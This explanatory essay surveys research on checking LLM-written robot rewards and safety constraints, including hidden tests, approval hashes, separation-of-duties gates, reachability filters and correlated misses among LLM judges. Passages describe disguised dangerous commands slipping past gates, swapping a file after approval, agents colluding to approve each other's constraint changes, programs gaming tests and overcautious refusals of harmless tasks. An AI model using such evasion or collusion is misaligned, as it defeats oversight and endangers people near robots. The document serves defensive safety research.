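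In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a builder whose program fails a check learns the input, the wrong behaviour and the requirement it broke, but never sees the test code. This makes it harder to write a program that passes the tests without meeting the requirements. Hiding a constraint from a robot in training is more difficult, because the robot learns where the limit is each time a shield blocks it or it is penalised for a violation. Some safety tests should therefore be kept out of training, so that engineers can use them on the finished robot.

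Giving the constraint's author a different objective from the task's matters when a search chooses among candidate constraints. A search that keeps whichever constraint leads to the most deliveries will favour lenient ones, much as Eureka's search favoured rewards without safety terms. Judging the constraint's author by the hazards it finds would remove this pressure and might reduce oversights. It wouldn't prevent misreadings, because a careful author can still misunderstand a variable.

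A person who approves the constraints can add knowledge that no model was given, such as the fact that the trays hold hot soup or that packers lean into the lane. *Who Verifies the Builder?* proposes a Verification Contract, a document that lists what the builder's program must satisfy and what evidence will count. A person approves the contract before any code is written, and it lists ambiguities as open questions. The paper's experiment did not include such contracts, so it does not show how well people would review them.

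Whether a person approves a constraint depends on what they are shown. If the model summarises the tray robot's constraint as "the robot keeps half a metre of clear space", a warehouse manager will probably approve it. A picture of the robot at a reading of 0.50, with its body overlapping the packer's, would show the manager the mistake at once.

The approval should also apply only to the version that the person read. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running software agents that enforces this for certain files. An agent may edit such a file, but only a person can approve it. The system stores the approval as a hash, a short code calculated from the file's exact contents, so any later edit cancels it. If a constraint file were protected this way, changing a threshold from 1.10 to 0.50 would require a new approval.

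### Planted faults and a fresh conversation

*Who Verifies the Builder?* tested some of these separations by planting 46 faults in ordinary software. One service handled documents and payments, another room bookings, and a third equipment loans, each with ten written requirements. The researchers wrote the first service. Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote the other two, so that the results wouldn't depend only on faults the researchers had designed. Each fault was a small edit that a basic set of tests missed and a hidden set caught.

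Claude Sonnet 5.5 built every service five times and wrote its own tests. Checkers in new conversations then wrote more tests. Some saw only the specification, and others also saw the program. A third group wrote tests from the specification, the researchers froze those tests, and the group added more after seeing the program. Checkers who had the program could also add tests to catch altered copies of it that their earlier tests had missed.

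The table shows the share of planted faults that each set of tests caught and the typical number of extra tokens (the units of text that models process) per run.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Bookings | Loans | Average | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | None |
| Same model, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 67,400 |
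| Same model, specification and program | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 76,400 |
| Same model, specification first, then program | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 125,900 |
| GPT-5.5, specification first, then program | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 69,800 |

The two-phase checker, in which Claude worked first from the specification and then from the program, caught 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). The improvement came from two of the services. On the loans service, the checker and the builder caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

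The builder's tests tended to miss details that the builder had coded correctly. In the payments service, for example, a key prevents a repeated request from charging a customer twice. The key must be tied to the user, but one fault tied it to the login session instead. A second fault did the same with the markers that track a user's place in a list. The builder's tests caught neither fault in five runs, while the two-phase checker caught them in 6 of 10 cases.

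Checkers that saw the program from the start did slightly better than those that saw only the specification. All of Claude's programs here were correct, and copying a correct program does no harm. The research on copying used only incorrect programs, so its findings need not conflict with this result. Without faulty programs, the experiment can't show how much withholding a faulty reward would help. It also didn't test shared misreadings.

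Working from the specification first also helped the checker find points the specification left open. It raised at least one question about such a point in 91.1 per cent of these runs. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the documents service, including whether an empty payment key is valid. The two-phase Claude checker raised that question in all five runs, while the builder, the checker that saw the program from the start and GPT-5.5 never did. An author who writes constraints before seeing a reward might likewise ask what `human_dist` measures, and a person who knew the answer could then correct the misunderstanding before it reached either function.

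### Whether the checker should be a different model

Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 made the two-phase checker worse. Claude had the higher catch rate on 13 faults, GPT-5.5 had it on none, and they tied on 33. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so the cause could be a difference in ability rather than the change of provider. GPT-5.5 also used little more than half as many tokens as Claude, so it may have done worse because it did less work.

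GPT-5.5's average equals the builder's, but its tests caught some different faults. The bookings service had 17 faults and five runs, which makes 85 chances to catch a fault. GPT-5.5's tests caught 78 and the builder's caught 72, so GPT-5.5's must have caught at least 6 of the 13 that the builder's missed. On the documents service, GPT-5.5's tests caught 51 of 70 and the builder's caught 54. Adding GPT-5.5's tests to the builder's would have given some extra protection, though less than adding tests from a second conversation with Claude.

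Mixing models did help in the experiments on voting programs and numerical estimates. Those results are compatible with the one here, because those experiments included wrong answers that a model tends to repeat, while the builder here only forgot to test things. A new conversation may be enough for oversights that vary between attempts, but if a model makes the same misreading every time, a different model or a person needs to write the constraint.

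Models can also fail in different ways without making up for each other's failures. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation on a computer. GPT-6 Astra treated "please execute this" as approval and never refused. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were more cautious and asked for confirmation even for some legitimate tasks.

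Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone could confirm its own request. On this measure, Claude let through 53 of 59 disguised dangerous commands, DeepSeek 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. If a command had needed permission from all three models, Claude and DeepSeek would together have stopped at most nine, and at least 50 would still have run. People answering the requests for confirmation might have stopped more.

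### Dividing control over an agent's actions

Jing's main experiment used four separate roles instead of relying on instructions to the model. A planner proposes an action, and a gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor later reviews the records. The gate is ordinary software that applies fixed rules, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

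The test had 313 cases, including 54 harmless tasks and 117 disguised dangerous commands that could run. The last arrangement in the table adds an operating-system sandbox, which limits where the agent can write files.

| Arrangement | Disguised commands allowed | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
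| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox provided much of the protection, cutting the share of disguised commands that got through from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent. It also caused all six refusals of harmless tasks, because it blocked writing in some places where the gate allowed it.

The 7.7 per cent figure comes from a simplified model of the sandbox. When Jing ran commands in the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6 per cent) had an effect. The near match is partly luck, because the model had not predicted that any of those five would get through. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted area, on a different disk volume.

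Other attacks exploited the approval process. An early version of the gate approved a description of a file without checking the file's contents, so an attacker could get approval for a harmless file, replace it and run the new one. Having the executor recheck the exact contents just before running the file raised the share of such attacks it blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 per cent. Single-use approvals stopped attackers from reusing old ones.

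These controls could protect a constraint from tampering, but they don't check whether it is right. If a person approved the tray robot's limit of 0.50, the gate would confirm that the file was unchanged and the robot would still hit the packer.

Jing also cites a warning from an industry analysis that agents can get around separation of duties by approving each other's requests. For example, an agent that writes rewards could get a constraint loosened by asking a second agent to propose the change and then approving the proposal as reviewer. The records would show two parties, although one agent both initiated and approved the change. Jing did not test collusion.

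Eisenach and colleagues address this problem by limiting what agents can authorise. In their system, no agent can grant itself a permission, and an agent created by another never starts with more authority than its creator. They proved both properties for the checks in the system's code. Unless a person gives an agent permission to change constraints, the agents can't obtain it by passing requests among themselves. These limits don't prevent shared misreadings, which require no extra permission.

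### Tokens, false alarms and human time

Among the same-model checkers, the two-phase one caught the most faults but used almost twice as many tokens as the one that worked only from the specification. A model writes a constraint once per task, so most of this extra token use happens only once. Having a model review every action costs much more. In Jing's test of instructions alone, the three models cost an average of 22 cents per decision, while the fixed gate used no tokens.

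False alarms are a bigger problem. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, the two-phase checker's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs if they had been used to decide releases automatically. Most of these alarms came from the researchers' test software, which couldn't run tests written in a certain format and recorded them as failures. After the researchers fixed this, the tests would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs. Only 0.7 per cent of the tests were truly wrong, but one failed test is enough to block a release.

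In one run, the builder correctly objected that the error was in how the test software called the tests, and left its program unchanged. A person should therefore read such objections before deciding which side is wrong. Similarly, a false alarm from a constraint shouldn't automatically loosen the limit.

Separation also slows the exchange of information. National Academies Press reports that, in the US Air Force's experience, the further the checkers were from the development team, the longer their findings took to reach developers. NIST warns that diverse technology adds complexity and management work, which can lead to mistakes.

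Human time is the hardest resource to save. *Who Verifies the Builder?* argues that people can keep up by reviewing the contract instead of the code, because the contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks. Eisenach and colleagues let agents take actions that the system can undo or has limited in advance. A second model reviews other actions, and a person is consulted only about those the review does not resolve. An error in a constraint can injure someone, so people should still check the constraint themselves. For the tray robot, that means checking one threshold and the meaning of one variable.

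## Constraints grounded outside the language model

A person who approves a model's constraint is still judging content that the model chose. That content can instead come from measurements of the robot, a safety standard or rules that people wrote. The model's misreadings then have fewer ways to affect the constraint, but in some of these systems the model still supplies a distance, the name of an object or a list of hazards.

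*ENPIRE* (2026) describes a system in which the reward and the safety constraints come from almost completely separate sources. Coding agents write the rewards for real robots, using a few minutes of recordings of successful and failed attempts. For inserting a pin, the reward checks the alignment in the camera image, the height of the robot's gripper and the estimated force. The researchers set the limits on where and how the robot may move, and crossing a limit ends the attempt and resets the robot. An agent that mistakes a badly placed pin for a success would train the robot to do the wrong thing, but only within those limits. The limits do not protect against a hazard inside the permitted space, such as somebody's hand.

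### Limits from recorded motion

In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues had GPT-4o steer a small wheeled robot. The model receives the robot's position, laser scanner readings and distance to the goal, and proposes the next three movements. A filter then computes the reachable set, which contains every position the robot could be in after each movement, and checks whether it overlaps an obstacle.

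The filter learns how the robot moves from 600 recorded steps in an empty space. For each planned movement $u_j$, it calculates

$$\hat{R}_{j+1} = M_j(\hat{R}_j, u_j) + W + Z_L + Z_\epsilon$$

where $\hat{R}_j$ is the set of states the robot could be in before the movement, and $M_j$ is a linear approximation of its response, fitted to the recordings. The other three terms enlarge the set. $W$ allows for random disturbances, $Z_L$ for the approximation's errors on the recorded steps, and $Z_\epsilon$ for further errors between those steps.

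If the set overlaps an obstacle, the filter adjusts the movements to remove the overlap. If it can't in time, the robot falls back on its last safe plan, which ends in a stop. Hafez and colleagues use this to prove that a robot that starts safe stays safe. As with RoboGuard's theorem, the guarantee holds whatever the model proposes. The simulated robot never collided in tests with three and five obstacles.

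GPT-4o contributes nothing to this constraint, so the model couldn't affect it by misreading `human_dist`. The prompt required a speed of at least 0.1 metres per second, because the model otherwise tended to answer zero, but the filter could still stop the robot. However, the model and the filter use the same laser scanner, so neither the plan nor the check accounts for an obstacle that the scanner misses.

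The proof assumes that obstacles stay still and that the robot senses all of them instantly. People in a warehouse walk about, so a filter there would need one of the other reachability methods that Hafez and colleagues mention. The filter also covers only collisions, and its emergency stop could spill hot soup on a packer.

### Rules that the model can't change

In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez put a shield between a language model and a simulated four-legged robot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turns each spoken-style command into 17 bits that set the robot's gait, speed and posture. People write the safety rules in a formal language. One rule limits speed to level 3 out of 15 on slippery ground. Software computes the shield from these rules before the robot starts.

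The shield reads the bits that the robot will act on, so a bad translation can make the robot disobey its user but can't make it break the rules. Under human commands, the robot broke the rules 495 times in 480 runs without the shield and never with it. The tests appear to count violations of the same rules that the shield enforces, so they don't show whether any rules were missing.

### Forms that the model fills in

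People can't write rules in advance for every room and object. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) had GPT-4o turn spoken-style safety instructions into a form with five fields: type of rule, object, distance to keep, maximum speed and maximum turning speed. Image-recognition software then finds the object, and a fixed filter keeps the robot within the limits. Su and colleagues suggest similarly restricting the model to safe templates when it writes rewards.

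With a form, the model can't reverse a sign or misuse `human_dist`, because fixed code does the calculation. In one version of the filter, this code adds a margin of 0.25 metres, the robot's own radius, to the distance in the form. An entry of 0.5 then leaves about half a metre of clear space, as the tray robot's constraint was meant to. The fields need precise labels, because the same entry would cause a collision if the form required the distance between centres and the model entered the clear space instead.

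Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4o 12 instructions five times each. It filled in the form correctly in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. Some instructions stated the distance, but vaguer ones, such as a warning to take extra care near stairs, left the model to choose the numbers. A model that underestimates how far soup can splash might set both the penalty in the reward and the distance in the form too low. Feng and colleagues also warn that an ambiguous instruction or an undetected object can make the filter protect the wrong area.

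### Hazards from safety standards

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which decides whether a robot should carry out a command. SafeGate adapts ideas from the international standards ISO 13482, for personal care robots, and ISO 12100, for machinery.

A language model first receives the command, a description of the scene, the robot's abilities and any known facts about the user. It looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangers that the completed task would leave behind. It does this for the task, then the surroundings, then the user. For each hazard, it records the severity, whether the robot can prevent it and how certain the model is. It also lists missing information.

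SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template and fills in the objects involved. The researchers wrote the first templates, which contain conditions that must always hold, conditions to check before certain actions, and conditions that stop the robot. If a hazard has no template, SafeGate prompts the user to create one.

SafeGate uses fixed rules to make the decision. It rejects a command that involves a severe hazard the robot can't prevent. It asks a person if critical information is missing, if it is unclear whether the robot can prevent a severe hazard, or if the model's assessment of a critical hazard is uncertain. Otherwise, it authorises the command and combines the templates' conditions into a contract. It checks the robot's plan against the contract, then checks again as the robot acts.

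The benchmark had 230 commands. SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. GPT-4o with a single prompt also authorised no unsafe commands, but only 43 safe ones. SafeGate's extra structure therefore reduced needless refusals rather than missed hazards. RoboGuard authorised 39 unsafe commands, far more than expected from its own tests, probably because its rules were too narrow for these hazards.

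The remaining commands were ambiguous, so the right response was to ask for more information. SafeGate asked in 28.3 per cent of these cases and GPT-4o in 91.3 per cent. The benchmark tested only the decision to authorise a command, so it doesn't show whether the limits in the templates would prevent injuries.

SafeGate can still miss a shared oversight, because it authorises a command when the model lists no hazards. Suppose the model that wrote the tray robot's reward did not account for spilled soup and also leaves it off the hazard list. SafeGate then won't apply the template for hot liquids, even if the library contains a good one. The model could also rate a serious hazard as moderate, or name the tray as the hot object instead of the soup. SafeGate could guard against the missing hazard by applying the template whenever a database marks an object as hot, though this might cause more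 refusals.

| System | Source of the limits | What the model supplies to the constraint | How an error can still affect both the task and the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ENPIRE* | Limits that researchers set | Nothing | People give the agent and the limits the same wrong information |
| Reachability filter, Hafez and colleagues | Recorded motion and laser readings | Nothing | The shared scanner misses an obstacle |
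| SafeTap, Rodríguez and Sánchez | Rules that people write | Nothing | The planner and the shield receive the same wrong sensor reading |
| Form, Feng and colleagues | A form and a fixed filter | Type of rule, object, distance and speeds | The model picks a wrong number or object |
| SafeGate, Obi and colleagues | Templates based on safety standards | Hazards, severity and objects | The model overlooks or underrates a hazard |

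### Whether fixed rules and model judges fail independently

None of these robot studies measured how often the model and the external constraint failed together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this for software agents, using safeguards that check each action before it runs. The safeguards were a set of 174 hand-written text patterns and four language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). They checked 1,119 actions from three collections, including 560 that they should have blocked.

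The correlation between two judges' misses ranged from 0.33 to 0.60, with a median of 0.43. The correlation between the patterns' misses and a judge's ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, with a median of 0.01. An action counted as missed if a safeguard only referred it to a person.

Claude Opus missed 61 of the 560 dangerous actions. The table uses the published counts to show how often the other safeguards also failed on those 61.

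| Second safeguard | Missed, all dangerous actions | Missed, actions that Claude Opus missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 19.1% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku | 13.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 44% |
| Fixed patterns | 13.9% | 11% |

Claude Haiku and the patterns miss actions at almost the same overall rate, but when Claude Opus has missed an action, the patterns are about one-fifth as likely as Haiku to miss it too. A model from a different developer helped less than the patterns did. In a further test, DeepSeek's errors correlated with the other judges' errors about as strongly as the Claude models' errors correlated with each other.

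Yang expresses this as the number of independent safeguards that a combination is worth. If $P$ is the share of dangerous actions that every safeguard misses, and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, the number is

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

Two judges are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent safeguards, and the patterns plus one judge are equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Adding the patterns to each possible group of three judges caught 86 more actions in total, while adding the fourth judge caught 22 more. When a referral to a person counted as a catch, the patterns added 31 catches and the fourth judge added 21.

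Judges miss some of the same actions because those actions are hard for any judge. Yang estimated each action's difficulty from how often the remaining safeguards missed it. Difficulty explained between 31.8 and 61.8 per cent of the excess shared misses, depending on which safeguards went into the estimate and how referrals were counted. The rest could come from shared blind spots or from difficulty that the estimate didn't capture. The patterns had almost no excess shared misses with the judges.

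This doesn't prove that the patterns and judges are independent, because so few dangerous actions got past both that a test meant to confirm it was inconclusive. Every safeguard missed most of the 558 risky scripts from another research team, and on those scripts the patterns and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

The patterns also missed 6 per cent of dangerous actions in two of the collections and 52.9 per cent in the third, which covered areas the patterns weren't written for, such as cloud services. Yang tested a fixed set of actions, not an agent trained to exploit the gaps.

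Yang's patterns differ from the judges in who wrote them and how they work, so the study can't show which difference matters more. A model-written cost function is also fixed code, but its content comes from the model, so the low correlations are not evidence that it would fail independently of a reward written by the same model.

### A ratio for shared failures

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure independence when AI models write software and check it for security flaws. The coincident-failure ratio is

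$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{escape}}}{P_{\text{emit}} \times P_{\text{miss}}}$$

$P_{\text{emit}}$ is the share of the builder's programs that contain a flaw, and $P_{\text{escape}}$ is the share that contain a flaw and pass the check. $P_{\text{miss}}$ is how often the checker misses flaws from sources other than the builder.

Suppose a builder puts flaws in 10 per cent of its programs, and the checker misses 20 per cent of flaws from other sources. If the two fail independently, 2 per cent of the programs should be flawed and still pass. If 6 per cent do, $\rho$ is 3, because the checker misses 60 per cent of the builder's flaws rather than 20 per cent. A similar calculation from the misses that Yang's safeguards share gives 4.2 for Claude Opus with Claude Haiku and 0.8 for Claude Opus with the patterns.

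Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of flaw, because a checker might be independent of the builder on memory errors but not on access rights. Companies should also repeat the measurement whenever either model changes, and keep the test flaws secret so that no one can tune a system to them.

Ghanem predicts that $\rho$ will be above 1 when the builder and the checker come from the same model, especially for errors of meaning. Ghanem also predicts that a difference in developer will be a poor guide to independence, which fits the DeepSeek result. The paper reports no experiment of its own. $\rho$ could also exceed 1 without any shared blind spot if the builder's flaws are harder to find than the others, so the two sets of flaws need to be equally hard to find.

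### Measuring the conditional miss rate

Ghanem's ratio can also be applied to rewards and constraints. Here, $\rho$ would be the conditional miss rate divided by the rate at which the constraint fails on wrong rewards written by other authors. Searches of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that measures errors in the reward and the constraint together.

The most similar experiment is Tetteh and Fleming's driving study, in which one image model, CLIP, supplied both a reward bonus and a signal for the Lagrange multiplier. However, CLIP's signal barely affected the multiplier, and they didn't measure shared errors.

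A direct study would need tasks with a safety measure that people write and withhold from all models. The measure should use the simulator's underlying state, such as whether two bodies touch, rather than variables like `human_dist` that could also mislead the people writing it. Models may have been trained on the costs in public benchmarks, so the tasks should be new.

The hidden measure should also judge what the robot does, not the form of the code. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) tested model-written Python modules on hidden tests written by people. One module passed 7 of 36 tests and another passed none of 13, though both met their own specifications. They failed because the tests expected particular names and parameters that the specifications had left open.

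For each task, a model would write a reward and a constraint under several arrangements:

- both in one answer
- both in one conversation, one after the other
- the constraint in a new conversation that includes the reward code
- the constraint in a new conversation without the reward code
- the constraint by another developer's model
- the constraint as a form that the model fills in
- a constraint that people write, for comparison

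The third and fourth arrangements would show whether errors in the rewards carry over into the constraints, as errors in programs sometimes carried over into the specifications that Wang and colleagues studied.

The researchers would then train a robot on each reward in three ways. Training without a constraint shows whether the reward is wrong, meaning that it leads the robot to cause harm above an agreed limit. Training with the model's constraint shows whether that constraint prevents the harm. Training with the hidden measure as the constraint shows whether the training method can enforce a correct constraint. If the harm continues even then, the enforcement is at least partly at fault.

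Each version needs several training runs. When Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of cars with the same settings, the share of episodes with very high costs differed by 7 to 8 percentage points. The study also has to record how well the robot does its job, or a constraint that makes it stand still would count as perfect. In the densest traffic, CLIP's signals reduced the share of episodes with very high costs from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent, but the share in which the car incurred no cost and achieved very little rose from 5.2 to 28.6 per cent.

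To predict what the miss rate would be if reward and constraint errors were independent, researchers need to know how often the constraints are faulty in general. Testing with a correct reward may not reveal a gap in a constraint, because the robot has no reason to exploit the gap. Researchers should therefore also test each constraint with a standard set of harmful rewards that people have written for the task.

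The comparison also has to allow for difficulty, and Yang's estimates show how much the answer can depend on which systems supply the difficulty ratings. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that failures in model-written code followed what the specification left out, and that stating every constraint roughly halved the failures. This suggests that people could instead sort tasks into bands by how much the description leaves out, before any model attempts them.

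Here is how the comparison might look for one arrangement, with invented numbers.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Wrong rewards | Faulty constraints | Both wrong, if independent within the band | Both wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 8 | 8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Hard | 100 | 40 | 40 | 16 | 29 |
| Total | 500 | 48 | 48 | 16.2 | 30 |

The conditional miss rate is 62.5 per cent (30 of 48). If the errors were independent across all 500 tasks, it would be 9.6 per cent. If they were independent within each difficulty band, it would be about 34 per cent. Difficulty therefore explains nearly half of the gap between 9.6 and 62.5 per cent. The rest could come from shared misreadings, copying or differences in difficulty within a band. Comparing arrangements would help separate these causes.

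Only the 48 wrong rewards count towards the conditional miss rate, so even with 500 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 48 to 75 per cent. Researchers could get more wrong rewards by choosing tasks with misleading variable names or incomplete descriptions, but the miss rate on those tasks might be higher than on ordinary ones.
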